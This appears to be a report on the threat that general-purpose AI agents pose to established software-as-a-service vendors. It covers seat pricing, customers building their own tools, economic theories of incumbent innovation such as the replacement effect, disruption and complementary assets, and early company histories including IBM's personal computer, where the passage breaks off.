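# The AI threat to established software firms, and how they respond

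## How software firms earn money and how AI could take it away

Organisations use business software to keep customer records, pay their staff, answer support requests and track projects. Since about 2000, the firms that sell it have increasingly rented it out over the internet, and many of them grew large that way. Since early 2026, investors, customers and some executives have been asking whether general-purpose AI will ruin these firms. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task without being built for each one. Model providers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop these models and sell access to them.

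The software firms are incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market when a new technology arrives. Some of them were newcomers during an earlier platform shift, which is a change in the basic technology on which people build, sell or use software. Young companies such as Salesforce, founded in 1999, rose to the top of the industry when programs moved from customers' own machines to the cloud.

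### One program, many renters

Under the older model, customers bought a software licence, then installed and maintained the program themselves. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) describes the history of commercial software as a gradual transfer of that work away from the customer. With software as a service (SaaS), the vendor runs the program and the customer rents access to it, usually by subscription.

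Such a program costs a lot to write but little to supply to each additional customer. Salesforce, which sells programs for customer relationship management (CRM), runs a single copy of its application for many organisations and keeps each one's data separate. In its financial year to January 2026, it took $39.4 billion in subscription and support revenue and spent $6.8 billion, about 17 cents on the dollar, on delivering the service. It spent another $6.0 billion on research and development and $14.3 billion on sales and marketing, its largest expense. A rival that uses AI to write an equivalent program cheaply therefore saves on research and development but still has to find customers. A customer that writes a tool for its own staff avoids the sales and marketing expense as well.

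Most business software is priced per seat, where a seat is one user's right to use the program. According to *Why ServiceNow, Salesforce and Atlassian Sold Off in 2026* (2026), an unsigned article on Technologies.org, Salesforce charges for each sales or service representative, Atlassian for each user of its project tracker Jira, and ServiceNow for each person who handles or approves requests in its IT, HR and support programs. This pricing suited vendors because customers bought more seats as they hired more people, which made revenue easy to forecast.

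Salesforce's contracts typically run for 12 to 36 months, and customers do not have to renew. Cancellations and reductions cost the company about 8 per cent of the annual value of its contracts each year. If that rate held and Salesforce sold nothing new, about 66 per cent of the value would remain after five years, compared with 42 per cent at twice the rate. So a fairly small change in how many customers stay makes a large difference to what the business is worth.

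Customers stay partly because of switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving to another product. Salesforce lists these among the obstacles to its growth, because many businesses it wants to win have put so much into adapting their current software that they may refuse to leave it. The same reluctance protects Salesforce from its rivals. Customers are most reluctant to replace a system of record, the program that holds an organisation's authoritative data, such as its payroll, accounts or customer list. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) gives core banking and personnel administration as examples. Organisations have usually bought such systems rather than built them, because the systems stay in use for a long time and have to satisfy auditors, and a vendor can spread the cost of compliance over all its customers.

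### What an AI agent adds

A chatbot returns text, while an AI agent carries out a task of many steps by using software tools itself. Cao breaks an agent into four parts: a language model that chooses the next action, a set of tools (a database, a file system, a program that runs code), a memory, and a planning mechanism that splits the request into steps. The agent runs in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool executes it, the result changes the state of the task, and the model picks the next action from there. Engineers write every rule of an ordinary program before anyone uses it, but an agent's model works out what to do while it runs, and may write a piece of code, use it once and discard it.

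Suppose a business wants to find customers who haven't paid and remind them. An accounting program can do that if its developers designed a list of overdue invoices and a button for sending reminders. An AI agent with access to the ledger, bank statement and email account can match payments to invoices, then draft and send the reminders, even if no programmer foresaw the request.

A coding agent plans, writes, tests and corrects software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) calls Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because it can help with any computer task that can be done by running code. In January 2026 Anthropic used the same technology in Cowork, a product for office work that can read, analyse and create files on a user's computer (Nolan, 2026,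 *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) measures benchmark tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and finds that the length of task leading agents can complete in half of attempts has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

Agents also raise the cost of serving each extra customer, because every model run incurs computing costs. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI price lists, finds that established vendors have mostly kept per-seat pricing and added usage pricing for AI, which charges for the amount of a service consumed, often through prepaid credits. Outcome pricing charges only for a completed result, such as a resolved customer query, and in the study's sample it occurs only in customer service.

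AI could cut a vendor's revenue by four separate routes, and a vendor may be safe from one and wide open to another.

### Customers need fewer seats

A retailer employs 100 people to answer customers and pays for 100 seats in a help-desk program. An AI agent starts resolving half of the queries, and the retailer stops replacing staff who leave. As its staff shrinks, the retailer pays for fewer seats, even though it has no complaints about the program.

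Salesforce lists a fall in the number of users at its customers as one cause of lost subscriptions. This appears under risk factors, the section of the annual report (Form 10-K) where US companies must list the main dangers to their business, so it shows only that the company sees the possibility.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that customers who adopt AI will employ fewer users. Atlassian found that its customers who use AI coding tools expand their paid Jira seats at a rate about 5 per cent higher than those who do not. This cannot show that AI caused the extra seats, because Atlassian chose to publish the comparison and fast-growing firms may be more inclined to use AI tools. But it is some evidence against the prediction that AI coding tools will drastically shrink the software teams that use Jira.

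A vendor can also sell the agent itself, as Salesforce does with Agentforce. The drawback of this defence is cannibalisation, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its existing ones. Each query that Agentforce settles is one fewer for a human worker whose seat the customer pays for.

### A general assistant does the task

Some companies rent a small program that turns photographs of receipts into an expense claim. Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) lists this job among Anthropic's examples for Cowork. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of receipt photos and asks, in plain language, for an expense report.

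In this case the employee keeps the job, the program is no longer needed, and the money goes to the model provider. Cowork at first came only with plans at $100 or $200 a month, but within four days, according to Willison, Anthropic had opened it to subscribers paying $20. The same subscription covers writing reports from notes and sorting out a messy folder, so the receipt program has to compete with something the customer may already be paying for. Nolan's article ran under a headline about a threat to dozens of startups.

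The damage depends on what else the vendor sells. An employer still needs to know who approved a claim, pay it and enter it in the accounts. A vendor that handles all of that has far more left to sell than one that only reads receipts.

### Customers build the tool themselves

Companies used to rent programs such as PDF editors without much thought, because hiring developers to write them would have cost far more. Choosing between making software and paying a vendor for it is called the build-or-buy decision. Malo and colleagues argue that coding agents may lead companies to build instead of buy, one task at a time, beginning with narrow, self-contained tools such as screen recorders and programs that merge PDF files.

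A customer can replace a product without copying all of it. In their example, an organisation that rents a professional image editor may use it only for cropping, removing backgrounds and exporting files, so a small tool that did just that would be an adequate replacement. They add that the possibility of building a replacement can matter before anyone cancels, because a customer who could credibly build one has more bargaining power at renewal.

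A company that builds its own tool then has to keep it working. Cao cites a benchmark, EvoClaw, on which agents scored above 80 per cent on isolated coding tasks but at most 38 per cent when they had to maintain a program through a long run of changes. Newer models have come out since that test, so the gap may have narrowed. Klotz expects companies to build simple utilities in-house, along with custom programs that give them an edge over competitors, but to keep getting most regulated and mission-critical systems from vendors. Vendors also have complementary assets, the things besides the technology that a firm needs to profit from it, such as distribution, data, support and customer trust. An agent that can copy a program's features does not supply these assets. Even so, Salesforce counts potential customers who develop their own applications among its current competitors.

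### Agents hide the vendor's interface

A CRM program is a database of customers with screens and rules added. In a podcast interview at the end of 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly described business applications as "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic", according to Windows Central's transcript. CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the basic operations on a record. *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024) reported that Nadella expected agents to take over the logic. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it stood to gain from that outcome.

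A salesperson would then tell an assistant to log a call and book a follow-up, and never open the CRM program. The vendor would still store the data, and may still earn something for it, but staff would no longer know its screens. It would have nowhere to show them its next product, and a price per person would be hard to justify when no person logs in. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) takes this idea furthest, describing a personalised interface at the top, a thin layer of shared protocols in the middle, and a market of competing specialist agents underneath. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of arrangement, but they accept that the cost of switching away from systems of record can keep large parts of the old structure in place.

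Vendors could plausibly gain from AI agents, because an agent that updates a record needs permissions, approval rules and an audit trail, which the system of record already has. Bill McDermott, chief executive of ServiceNow, told Fortune (2026) that ServiceNow was becoming the central hub through which customers reach the data and tools that agents need. Salesforce wants the same position for its own products, and wants people to talk to agents in Slack, its messaging program. Not every vendor can be the hub, and the model providers want the user's attention too. Salesforce already lists among its competitors AI companies whose products may "displace established user interfaces".

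### Broad products and narrow ones

In his interview, McDermott also divided SaaS roughly into two kinds. "Feature" SaaS does one narrow thing, like Zoom for meetings or Dropbox for file transfers. "Functional" SaaS serves a whole department, like Salesforce for sales or Workday for personnel. He predicted that ServiceNow and the language models would automate both. As the head of ServiceNow, he has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the distinction is useful.

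A general assistant or a customer's own program can replace a narrow tool, because the tool has few functions and low switching costs. A broad system of record is much harder to replace, but it has many seats to lose, and an agent would hide its screens from users. A vendor whose customers employ fewer people can charge for usage or outcomes instead and perhaps recover the revenue, but new prices do little if customers no longer need the product.

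### What would count as an existential threat

An existential threat to a firm is a danger that it will close, sell itself in distress or shrink to a remnant. A fall in its share price is not enough, because the business may still be growing. An investment of $100 in Salesforce shares in January 2021 had become $151 by January 2025 but only $94 by January 2026, a loss of more than a third in a year. Over that year the company's revenue rose 10 per cent and its operating profit rose from $7.2 billion to $8.3 billion.

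A software firm's results can also look healthy after its business has started to weaken. Salesforce spreads most subscription revenue over the length of the contract, and warns investors that a downturn in new business may not show in its results immediately. With contracts of up to three years, a vendor could report growth for some time after its customers began planning to leave.

"Survived" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that a firm still exists, that it kept its old market, or that it won a leading place in the new one. In 2035, a help-desk vendor might still be trading with a tenth of its staff. It might still sell most of the world's help-desk seats, though few companies want any. Or it might have given up selling seats and become a leading seller of AI support agents. Citing an old company's continued existence as proof that incumbents withstand new technology leaves out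 how the company did in either market.

### From December 2024 to December 2026

Malo and colleagues date the arrival of coding agents to February 2025. Stock market investors became alarmed in January 2026, after Anthropic released Cowork on the 12th. By the 18th, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026), SaaS shares had lost 15 per cent since the start of the year, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting programs, had just had its worst week since 2022. On 28 January ServiceNow forecast quarterly subscription revenue of about $3.65 billion, above the $3.58 billion analysts had expected, but Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that investors were as anxious as before.

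Commentators named the episode the "SaaSocalypse". An index of 153 listed enterprise software firms had fallen 23.8 per cent by 10 April, according to *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体, 2026). Software shares partly recovered over the summer, after company results and orders began to come in. On 26 August Salesforce (2026) reported quarterly revenue up 11 per cent, though more than four percentage points of that growth came from Informatica, a data-management company it had bought the previous November.

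The autumn was even worse for software firms. According to *Why ServiceNow, Salesforce and Atlassian Sold Off in 2026*, ServiceNow lost about a third of its market value in one week after its late-October results, while its sales were still growing. In November, according to the same article, the help-desk vendor Zendesk dropped seat limits from its new AI plans.

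## Why established firms fail or survive: the theories and their tests

Since the 1960s, economists and management scholars have argued about why established firms so often lose to newcomers when technology changes, and why some don't. They have proposed several explanations. A firm may have too little to gain from the new product, or its managers may misjudge the product. It may want to make the product but be badly organised to do so. Even if it makes a good one, the profit may go to whoever controls the customers, or a larger company may give the same thing away. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others, and the explanations imply conflicting strategies for software vendors.

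### What an incumbent gains by launching first

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked who has more reason to pay for an invention that cuts production costs: a monopolist, or an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. Suppose the invention cuts the cost of one unit from c to c′. Arrow called it drastic if a monopolist using the new method would charge less than c, so that nobody could profitably sell anything made the old way. The inventor of a drastic invention collects the whole monopoly profit, P′. A monopolist would also collect P′, but it was already earning P, so it gains only P′ − P and has less reason to pay.

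The ranking is the same for a smaller improvement. The inventor can charge producers a royalty of c − c′ on everything the competitive industry sells. The monopolist gains less than c − c′ on each unit of its own output, and it sells less than a competitive industry does. Economists call this the replacement effect, because an incumbent that launches something new replaces its own profits rather than another firm's, as a newcomer would.

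Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent for the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer bid for a patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more is certain to win it. Gilbert's 2006 survey of this literature, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains why the incumbent will often outbid the newcomer.

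An example shows how the two arguments fit together. An incumbent earns 100 a year from its present product and would earn 120 if it launched the new product itself. If an entrant launched it instead, the entrant would earn 60 and the incumbent's earnings would fall to 40.

| Who launches the new product | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 120 | 0 |
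| The entrant | 40 | 60 |

In Arrow's case, where there is no threat of entry, the incumbent gains 20 by launching, whereas an entrant would gain 60. If the entrant is certain to launch unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent earns 120 by launching and 40 by waiting. Launching is then worth 80 to the incumbent, more than the 60 it is worth to the entrant. This result depends on a single firm earning more (120) than two rivals earn together (60 + 40), because rivals push each other's prices down. Economists call this the efficiency effect.

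Most incumbents are somewhere between these cases. If an incumbent puts the probability of entry at p, launching is worth 20 + 60p to the incumbent, which exceeds the entrant's 60 only when p is above two-thirds. At a probability of one-half, for example, the launch is worth 50 to the incumbent.

Launching first is worth 80 only because it shuts the entrant out. Gilbert says this requires that the highest bidder gets the patent, that the patent covers the only way into the market, and that the incumbent has no competitors in its old business. Software vendors have no such patent on AI agents, and any firm with access to a capable model can build an agent. If the entrant launches whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent earns 50 with a competing product and 40 without one, launching is worth 10 to the incumbent, half of what it was worth with no threat of entry.

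That changes once the old product is losing value anyway. If a vendor would earn only 10 five years from now without an agent, but still earn 50 with one, launching is worth 40. The replacement effect is strongest while the existing seats look safe, so a vendor can have sensible financial reasons to delay in the same years when a head start would help it most.

In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum changed the model by making the race uncertain, so that spending more raises a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. For drastic inventions, the incumbent then invests less than the challenger because, as Arrow argued, it keeps collecting the old profits until somebody succeeds. Gilbert notes that this can reverse when customers regard the old and new products as close substitutes. In some numerical examples, the incumbent then invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. An incumbent may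 also earn more from the new product than a newcomer could, because it can sell both versions and charge different customers different prices. For example, a help-desk vendor could sell seats to one customer and an AI agent to another.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the incumbent's victory depends on a ban on trading patents. If firms can sell the rights, an entrant that develops the technology more efficiently always wins the race. Similarly, software vendors can rent a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they have little reason to outspend either company on developing one.

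Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that firms innovate when doing so will win or protect profitable sales, and that high switching costs weaken this incentive because few customers will move whether or not a firm innovates. Switching costs protect vendors of payroll or accounting systems, but also mean they lose little in the short run by not innovating.

### Disk drives: a test of the incentives

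The hard disk drive industry is an unusually good place to test these arguments. Drives shrank in steps, and each new size required a new arrangement of components, new assembly lines and much trial and error. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the industry from 1981 to 1998. An earlier draft with the same title (Igami, 2013) counted 178 firms in DISK/TREND, an annual report on the industry. Only about half of the firms making one generation of drives moved to the next, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

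Igami concentrated on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both went into desktop computers and so competed for the same buyers. The raw figures show that incumbents were late but not why, so Igami built a model in which every maker of old drives decides each year whether to quit, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive. Potential entrants decide whether to enter.

Igami fitted the model in three steps. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size for the other, which determines how much of its old business an incumbent would lose to its own new drive. From those estimates, Igami calculated production costs and then the yearly profit of each type of firm for any number of competitors. Finally, Igami searched for the one-off costs that best explained what the firms had done.

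Incumbents were late in moving to the new drive even though the move cost them less than it cost entrants (1.99 against 4.60 on the model's scale). The entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a drive business, part of which they could recover by selling the business. Igami also allows that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself.

Igami then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, Igami split each incumbent into two imaginary firms, one that kept the old drives and one that could launch the new drive without considering the effect on the old. In the draft, this closed about half of the gap in timing between incumbents and entrants. The published estimate is that cannibalisation explains at least 57 per cent of the gap. When Igami instead removed the firms' wish to get in ahead of each other, the draft's gap widened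 by more than half, so the motive Gilbert and Newbery described was also strong.

Incumbents had only a short time to adopt the new drive. In the fitted model, an incumbent's chance of doing so in a given year rose to 37 per cent as 1988 approached, then fell to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, so another had little to gain by joining them.

This is the most careful test of any theory in this section, but it has limits. It covers one change in one industry, and Igami could not provide margins of error for the cost estimates in the draft. Igami also assumed that every firm foresaw demand and production costs correctly, so if incumbents delayed partly because they misjudged the new drive, the model would attribute that part of the delay to something else.

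If software follows the pattern of disk drives, vendors will be able to build agents but will hold back, especially on agents that replace their highest-priced seats. Seat pricing could make them more reluctant. Computer makers replaced each old drive with one new one, but when an agent takes over half of a retailer's customer queries, the vendor may lose dozens of seats and gain one contract. A vendor that charges by usage has less to lose and should move sooner.

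### Disruption from below

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School also began with disk drives but explained failure differently. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), and in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) with Michael Raynor, he argued that firms fail because they are well managed. They listen to their best customers and improve the product every year, until it does more than most people need. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual standards but simpler and cheaper. The incumbent ignores the newcomer if it starts in a new market, or gives up its low-paying customers if the newcomer goes after them, because those sales look less attractive than the rest of its business. The newcomer's product improves until the incumbent's main customers want it too.

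In Arrow's theory, the incumbent correctly calculates that it should wait. Christensen and Raynor wrote that "disruption has a paralyzing effect on industry leaders." In Christensen's theory, the incumbent has the skills to respond and would be better off doing so, but its procedures for allocating money are designed to favour existing customers.

Christensen maintained that case histories were the proper test of the theory, so Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh went through his. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they took the 77 examples in the two books and questioned at least one expert on each. They did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. Most of the roughly 80 experts were academics, and the rest had written histories of the industries, analysed them for investors or worked in them. Digitopoly's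 *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives the count for each element of the theory:

| Element | Cases, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases had all four. To "flounder" meant to lose substantial market share, which falls well short of an existential threat. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, described this definition as the hardest part of the study to settle. Even by that standard, incumbents did not flounder in 29 of the cases that Christensen and Raynor had picked to illustrate their theory. Some of the supposed victims could not reasonably have responded. National postal services, for instance, had little control over their prices or labour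 practices and none of the skills needed to run an email service.

Replies soon followed. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, said the share of cases that met all four conditions was meaningless. He argued that Christensen set out only to identify which inferior products are likely to take the leader's customers, not to explain every business decline.

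Bienenstock has a point about the headline figure, because requiring four things at once will always produce a small number. If the elements were unrelated, the counts in the table would imply between four and five complete matches, so seven is slightly more than chance. The count for overshooting does hurt the theory. Overshooting is supposed to give the cheap newcomer its opening, yet the experts found it in only 17 of the theory's own examples, fewer than a quarter. Vázquez Sampere is right that one expert per industry is thin evidence, but a great many of the experts would have to be mistaken for overshooting to have occurred in a majority of cases.

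Christensen's own forecasts did not do much better. He and a co-author expected 1.8-inch drives to displace the makers of 2.5-inch ones, but the smaller drives are no longer made. He also disparaged the iPhone's prospects, then later decided that it was disruptive, though to personal computers rather than to other phones. Konno (2026) closely read 149 documents on the theory and still saw a need for a new definition of disruptive innovation. A theory that can be reinterpreted so freely is hard to refute, and that makes it a weak guide to what will happen to any particular firm.

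Still, Salesforce and Intuit's QuickBooks, an accounting program, are among the few close fits with Christensen's theory. An expert told King and Baatartogtokh that managers in relationship-management software had overlooked the threat from Salesforce. Both companies, whose shares investors were selling in early 2026, had themselves risen in the way Christensen described.

For software vendors facing AI, the overshooting argument is more plausible than it was for most of the 77 cases. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that rents a professional image editor to crop pictures, which is far more program than it needs. If the theory is right, the danger is at the simple end of the market, in narrow tools and among customers who use a small part of a large product. Other parts of the theory fit badly. Coding agents started with software developers, who are demanding customers,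 and Cowork was at first available only on the more expensive plans. Incumbents such as Salesforce and ServiceNow also talk about AI a great deal, so if they fail, it will be hard to attribute that to not noticing it.

An entrant's timing could still put established firms at a disadvantage. *Disruptive Timing* presents a model in which the entrant chooses when to enter, and its choice can lead the incumbent to delay switching technology or never switch. An AI model provider that sells to software vendors for some years before offering its own applications might have that effect, whether or not it planned to.

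King and Baatartogtokh suggested several more ordinary explanations for the 77 cases, and some of them apply well to software. In at least 30 per cent of the cases, new opportunities set off a rush in which newcomers outnumbered established firms. If 50 start-ups and five incumbents each have the same chance of finding the best AI product for some task, a start-up will find it 91 per cent of the time, even if no incumbent makes a mistake. In at least 40 per cent, a change in the economics of scale left room for fewer firms. Other firms were already weakened by legacy costs when the newcomer arrived, as American steel companies were by pension and health-care promises. Software firms rarely have pension costs on that scale, but some have very large sales forces that a cheaper product could not support.

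These explanations lead to different advice. Christensen recommended that incumbents fight for the new market, if necessary through a semi-independent unit. King advises them to work out first what winning would be worth. Kodak built a digital camera business that at one point held 28 per cent of the North American market, but cameras without film earned too little to support the company, and it went bankrupt. Fujifilm used its chemical expertise to make coatings for flat-panel displays and other products, and prospered. A vendor of PDF tools that wins the market for AI-written PDF tools may end up like Kodak, since customers can make their own tools.

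### When the parts fit together differently

A firm can understand every component of a product and still lose to a rival that connects them in a new way. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued this in 1990, drawing on the history of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Companies tend to organise their departments around the parts of the existing product, and engineers learn which colleagues to consult and which problems they can safely ignore. These habits save time until the design changes, but then they lead engineers to miss problems that now matter, even when the firm has enough money, skill and warning.

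*The Other Disruption* (2017) applies the idea to smartphones. The iPhone forced established makers to completely redesign how they made phones, and only newer makers such as Samsung, which had no old production model to defend, could seriously challenge it. According to the article, this kind of change threatens a company's survival more than the kind Christensen described, though some incumbents survive it repeatedly and even thrive on it.

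Business software looks vulnerable here. A vendor typically has separate people working on a program's database, rules and screens. Testers used to checking a fixed set of rules can't cover everything an agent might do. Permissions also become harder, because someone has to decide what an agent may do for a user who isn't watching. A vendor that leaves its departments as they are will tend to add a chat window beside the old screens and market it as an agent.

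Henderson and Clark's argument therefore predicts that established firms will be willing to change but will make bad products, whereas Arrow's predicts that they will be able to make good products but will release them late. Igami's findings are some evidence against Henderson and Clark's argument. Moving to 3.5-inch drives also meant working out how to rearrange the parts, and incumbents could do it at lower overall cost than entrants. Igami concluded that cannibalisation could explain much of what scholars had taken for organisational inertia. But a maker of 5.25-inch drives that switched to 3.5-inch ones was still making disk drives for the same computer companies. The change from screens to agents alters what a software vendor sells, how it charges and who or what uses the product, so old habits can cause more mistakes.

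### What else the customer needs

None of these theories explains why a firm with an inferior new product sometimes keeps its customers. David Teece argued in 1986 that if competitors can easily copy a new technology, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets they can't copy.

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, tested the idea on the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, when the basic technology changed radically three times. The established makers invested heavily in the new machines but often built worse ones than the newcomers did. However, they also had sales and service networks, and libraries of typefaces that printers wanted to keep using and newcomers could not easily supply. How the established firms fared depended on whether assets like these kept their value under the new technology.

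Tripsas's study shows that the quality of the new product only partly decided the outcome. Tripsas followed one industry through three upheavals, which is a better design than collecting separate success stories. But three is a small sample, and a long history leaves the historian plenty of choice about what to emphasise.

A system of record is a close software equivalent of the typeface library, because it contains years of a customer's data, its approval rules and the settings its staff have built up. Teece's argument implies that a payroll vendor with a mediocre AI agent could keep its customers, while the vendor of a receipt-scanning program with an excellent agent could not, because it offers little else that they need. Even customers who stay with the payroll vendor could buy fewer seats.

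The main question is which of these assets keep their value despite AI. The records do, as long as agents have to get them from the vendor. Agents directly reduce the value of staff's familiarity with the vendor's screens. The sales force falls in between, since it still matters when a hospital chooses a personnel system but hardly at all when an employee asks an assistant to write a small tool.

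This also affects whom an incumbent should work with. When newcomers can protect their technology and incumbents hold the specialised assets needed to sell it, the two sides usually do better by cooperating, as drug companies and biotechnology start-ups did. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argued that incumbents do best to cooperate with one another against the newcomers when a radically new technology replaces the incumbents' complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and sales. So a software vendor whose data and customer relationships remain valuable should make deals with the model providers, while one that expects AI assistants to take over its relationship with the customer should work with other vendors.

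Newcomers also have reasons to cooperate, though perhaps not at first, because incumbents are wary of a start-up whose technology does not yet work as well as their own. In *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, Marx, Gans and Hsu found that such start-ups in the speech recognition industry tended to sell their own products first and then switch to cooperating with incumbents. An AI start-up that is taking a vendor's customers now may later become its supplier or subsidiary.

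### When a larger product absorbs a smaller one

Complementary assets help a vendor more against a rival that sells one better product than against a company that adds the vendor's function to something customers already have. Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne called the second strategy platform envelopment. For example, RealNetworks offered consumers cheap or free software for playing video over the internet and earned its money from the companies that streamed it. Then Microsoft built streaming into Windows NT, its server operating system, and those companies had much less reason to pay RealNetworks. A firm that sells a single product can often respond to such an attack only by changing how it makes money or selling itself to the attacker.

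If an employee already has a general assistant, a smaller firm that charges $8 a month for a receipt-scanning program has to make it worth at least $8 a month more than the assistant. Meanwhile, the assistant's provider gains a reason for customers to stay without having to win each of them separately.

Envelopment works best when many of the same people use both products and the products are not versions of the same thing, because people won't pay extra for a bundle if they would use only one of the programs in it. General-purpose AI fits these conditions unusually well, since office workers of every kind already use it and it can take on tasks from many different programs. But a model provider pays for computing each time an agent runs, whereas Microsoft could add its streaming software to another copy of Windows at almost no cost once the software was written. A provider therefore can't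 include unlimited heavy use in a flat subscription, so a vendor whose customers run very large numbers of tasks may be safer than one whose customers run a few.

The attacker can be a broad software vendor as well as a model provider. Such a vendor can add an AI agent to a subscription that thousands of companies already have, and a start-up selling only that agent will then face the problem RealNetworks faced. Bill McDermott's ambition to make ServiceNow the hub for other companies' agents is a plan to own the larger product. The theory does not predict which firm will own it.

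The evidence for envelopment is weaker than the evidence for cannibalisation or complementary assets. The attack on RealNetworks worked, but a proper test would also count the bundles that customers ignored, which are less well documented.

### Where the predictions collide

All of these theories imply trouble for firms that sell a narrow tool. They differ on broad vendors such as Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow.

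Christensen recommended separate units, and Igami's simulation seems to support him, because incumbents launched much earlier when a separate firm made the decision. But a separate AI unit would have to do without many of the assets Tripsas found valuable. A customer service agent, for example, needs the vendor's records, permissions and sales staff, and the people in charge of those report to managers whose seat licenses the agent will replace. If the unit works closely enough with the rest of the firm to use these assets, those managers can slow it down.

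An early launch is also not always in the owners' interest. Igami's incumbents held back because waiting was more profitable, and some did better by running down the old business than they would have by becoming the thirteenth maker of a new drive. An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed said managers in general behave this way. Firms with the right capabilities tend to adopt the new technology, while weaker ones "play out their hands" in a declining market. Shareholders may be content with that, though by this report's definition the firm has shrunk to a remnant.

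Partnership is just as contentious. Teece's reasoning favours a deal between a vendor that has the customers and a model provider that has the technology. In envelopment theory, the provider is a potential attacker, and the same deal lets it learn which functions customers value while the vendor's users get used to its assistant. Both could be true at different times, if the deal is profitable for the vendor for several years and then leads to the loss of its market.

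Evidence from the next few years could distinguish between some of these explanations. If cannibalisation is the main obstacle, vendors that depend most on per-seat pricing should launch agents late, or price them so that customers have little reason to cut staff, while vendors that charge for usage move first. If Henderson and Clark are right, seat-based vendors will launch on time but their agents will be poor. It would support Teece if customers stayed with a vendor despite a poor agent. The envelopment theory would gain support if customers left a vendor with a good agent because their AI assistant now does enough. A fall in a vendor's revenue would not be enough to show which of these happened.

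## Company histories from earlier platform shifts

Christensen advised incumbents to develop a threatening new product in a separate unit. The main objection was that the unit would lose the use of its parent's customers and reputation. IBM and Microsoft both tried separate units, in two of the best-documented platform shifts in computing. Their histories, and those of Siebel, Adobe and Nokia, show what managers knew, decided and argued about, which share prices and surveys rarely do. They are much weaker evidence of what usually happens, because people remember these firms for how they succeeded or failed.

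### IBM and the personal computer

In the 1970s IBM dominated computing for large organisations. Its sales force knew its customers very well, and it was good at bringing other people's inventions into its own product line. It did badly in smaller machines. Its 4300 computer, meant to compete with rivals' minicomputers, was a compromise between several IBM divisions, and most buyers preferred the rival machines. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how IBM's managers applied the lesson of the 4300 to the personal computer (PC).

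When companies began buying PCs for office staff in the late 1970s, a small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, was already studying every model on the market. Its leader, Bill Lowe, persuaded top management to approve a machine that would be ready in under a year, instead of the two or three years IBM's normal methods would have taken. The group reported directly to the chief executive, Frank Cary. Any senior manager who objected to its plans had to travel to headquarters immediately to explain, and for a year nobody did. The group bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, then a firm of about 32 people. It published technical details so that outsiders could write programs for the machine, and it sold through shops such as Sears as well as IBM's own sales force.

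IBM launched the PC in 1981. The official forecast was for sales of a little over 200,000 machines, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

IBM's PC division was by then causing trouble for the rest of the company. In 1983 it had brought out the PCjr, a home computer with a keyboard that people inside and outside IBM ridiculed. The PCjr's sales would have satisfied a small firm, but IBM sold mainframes on its reputation for reliability, and managers in the older divisions argued that the PC group was damaging that reputation. Salespeople were unhappy too, because they earned no commission when Sears sold a PC to one of their customers. IBM removed the division's direct line to the chief executive in 1983, and in January 1985 it gave control of sales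 through dealers to another division.

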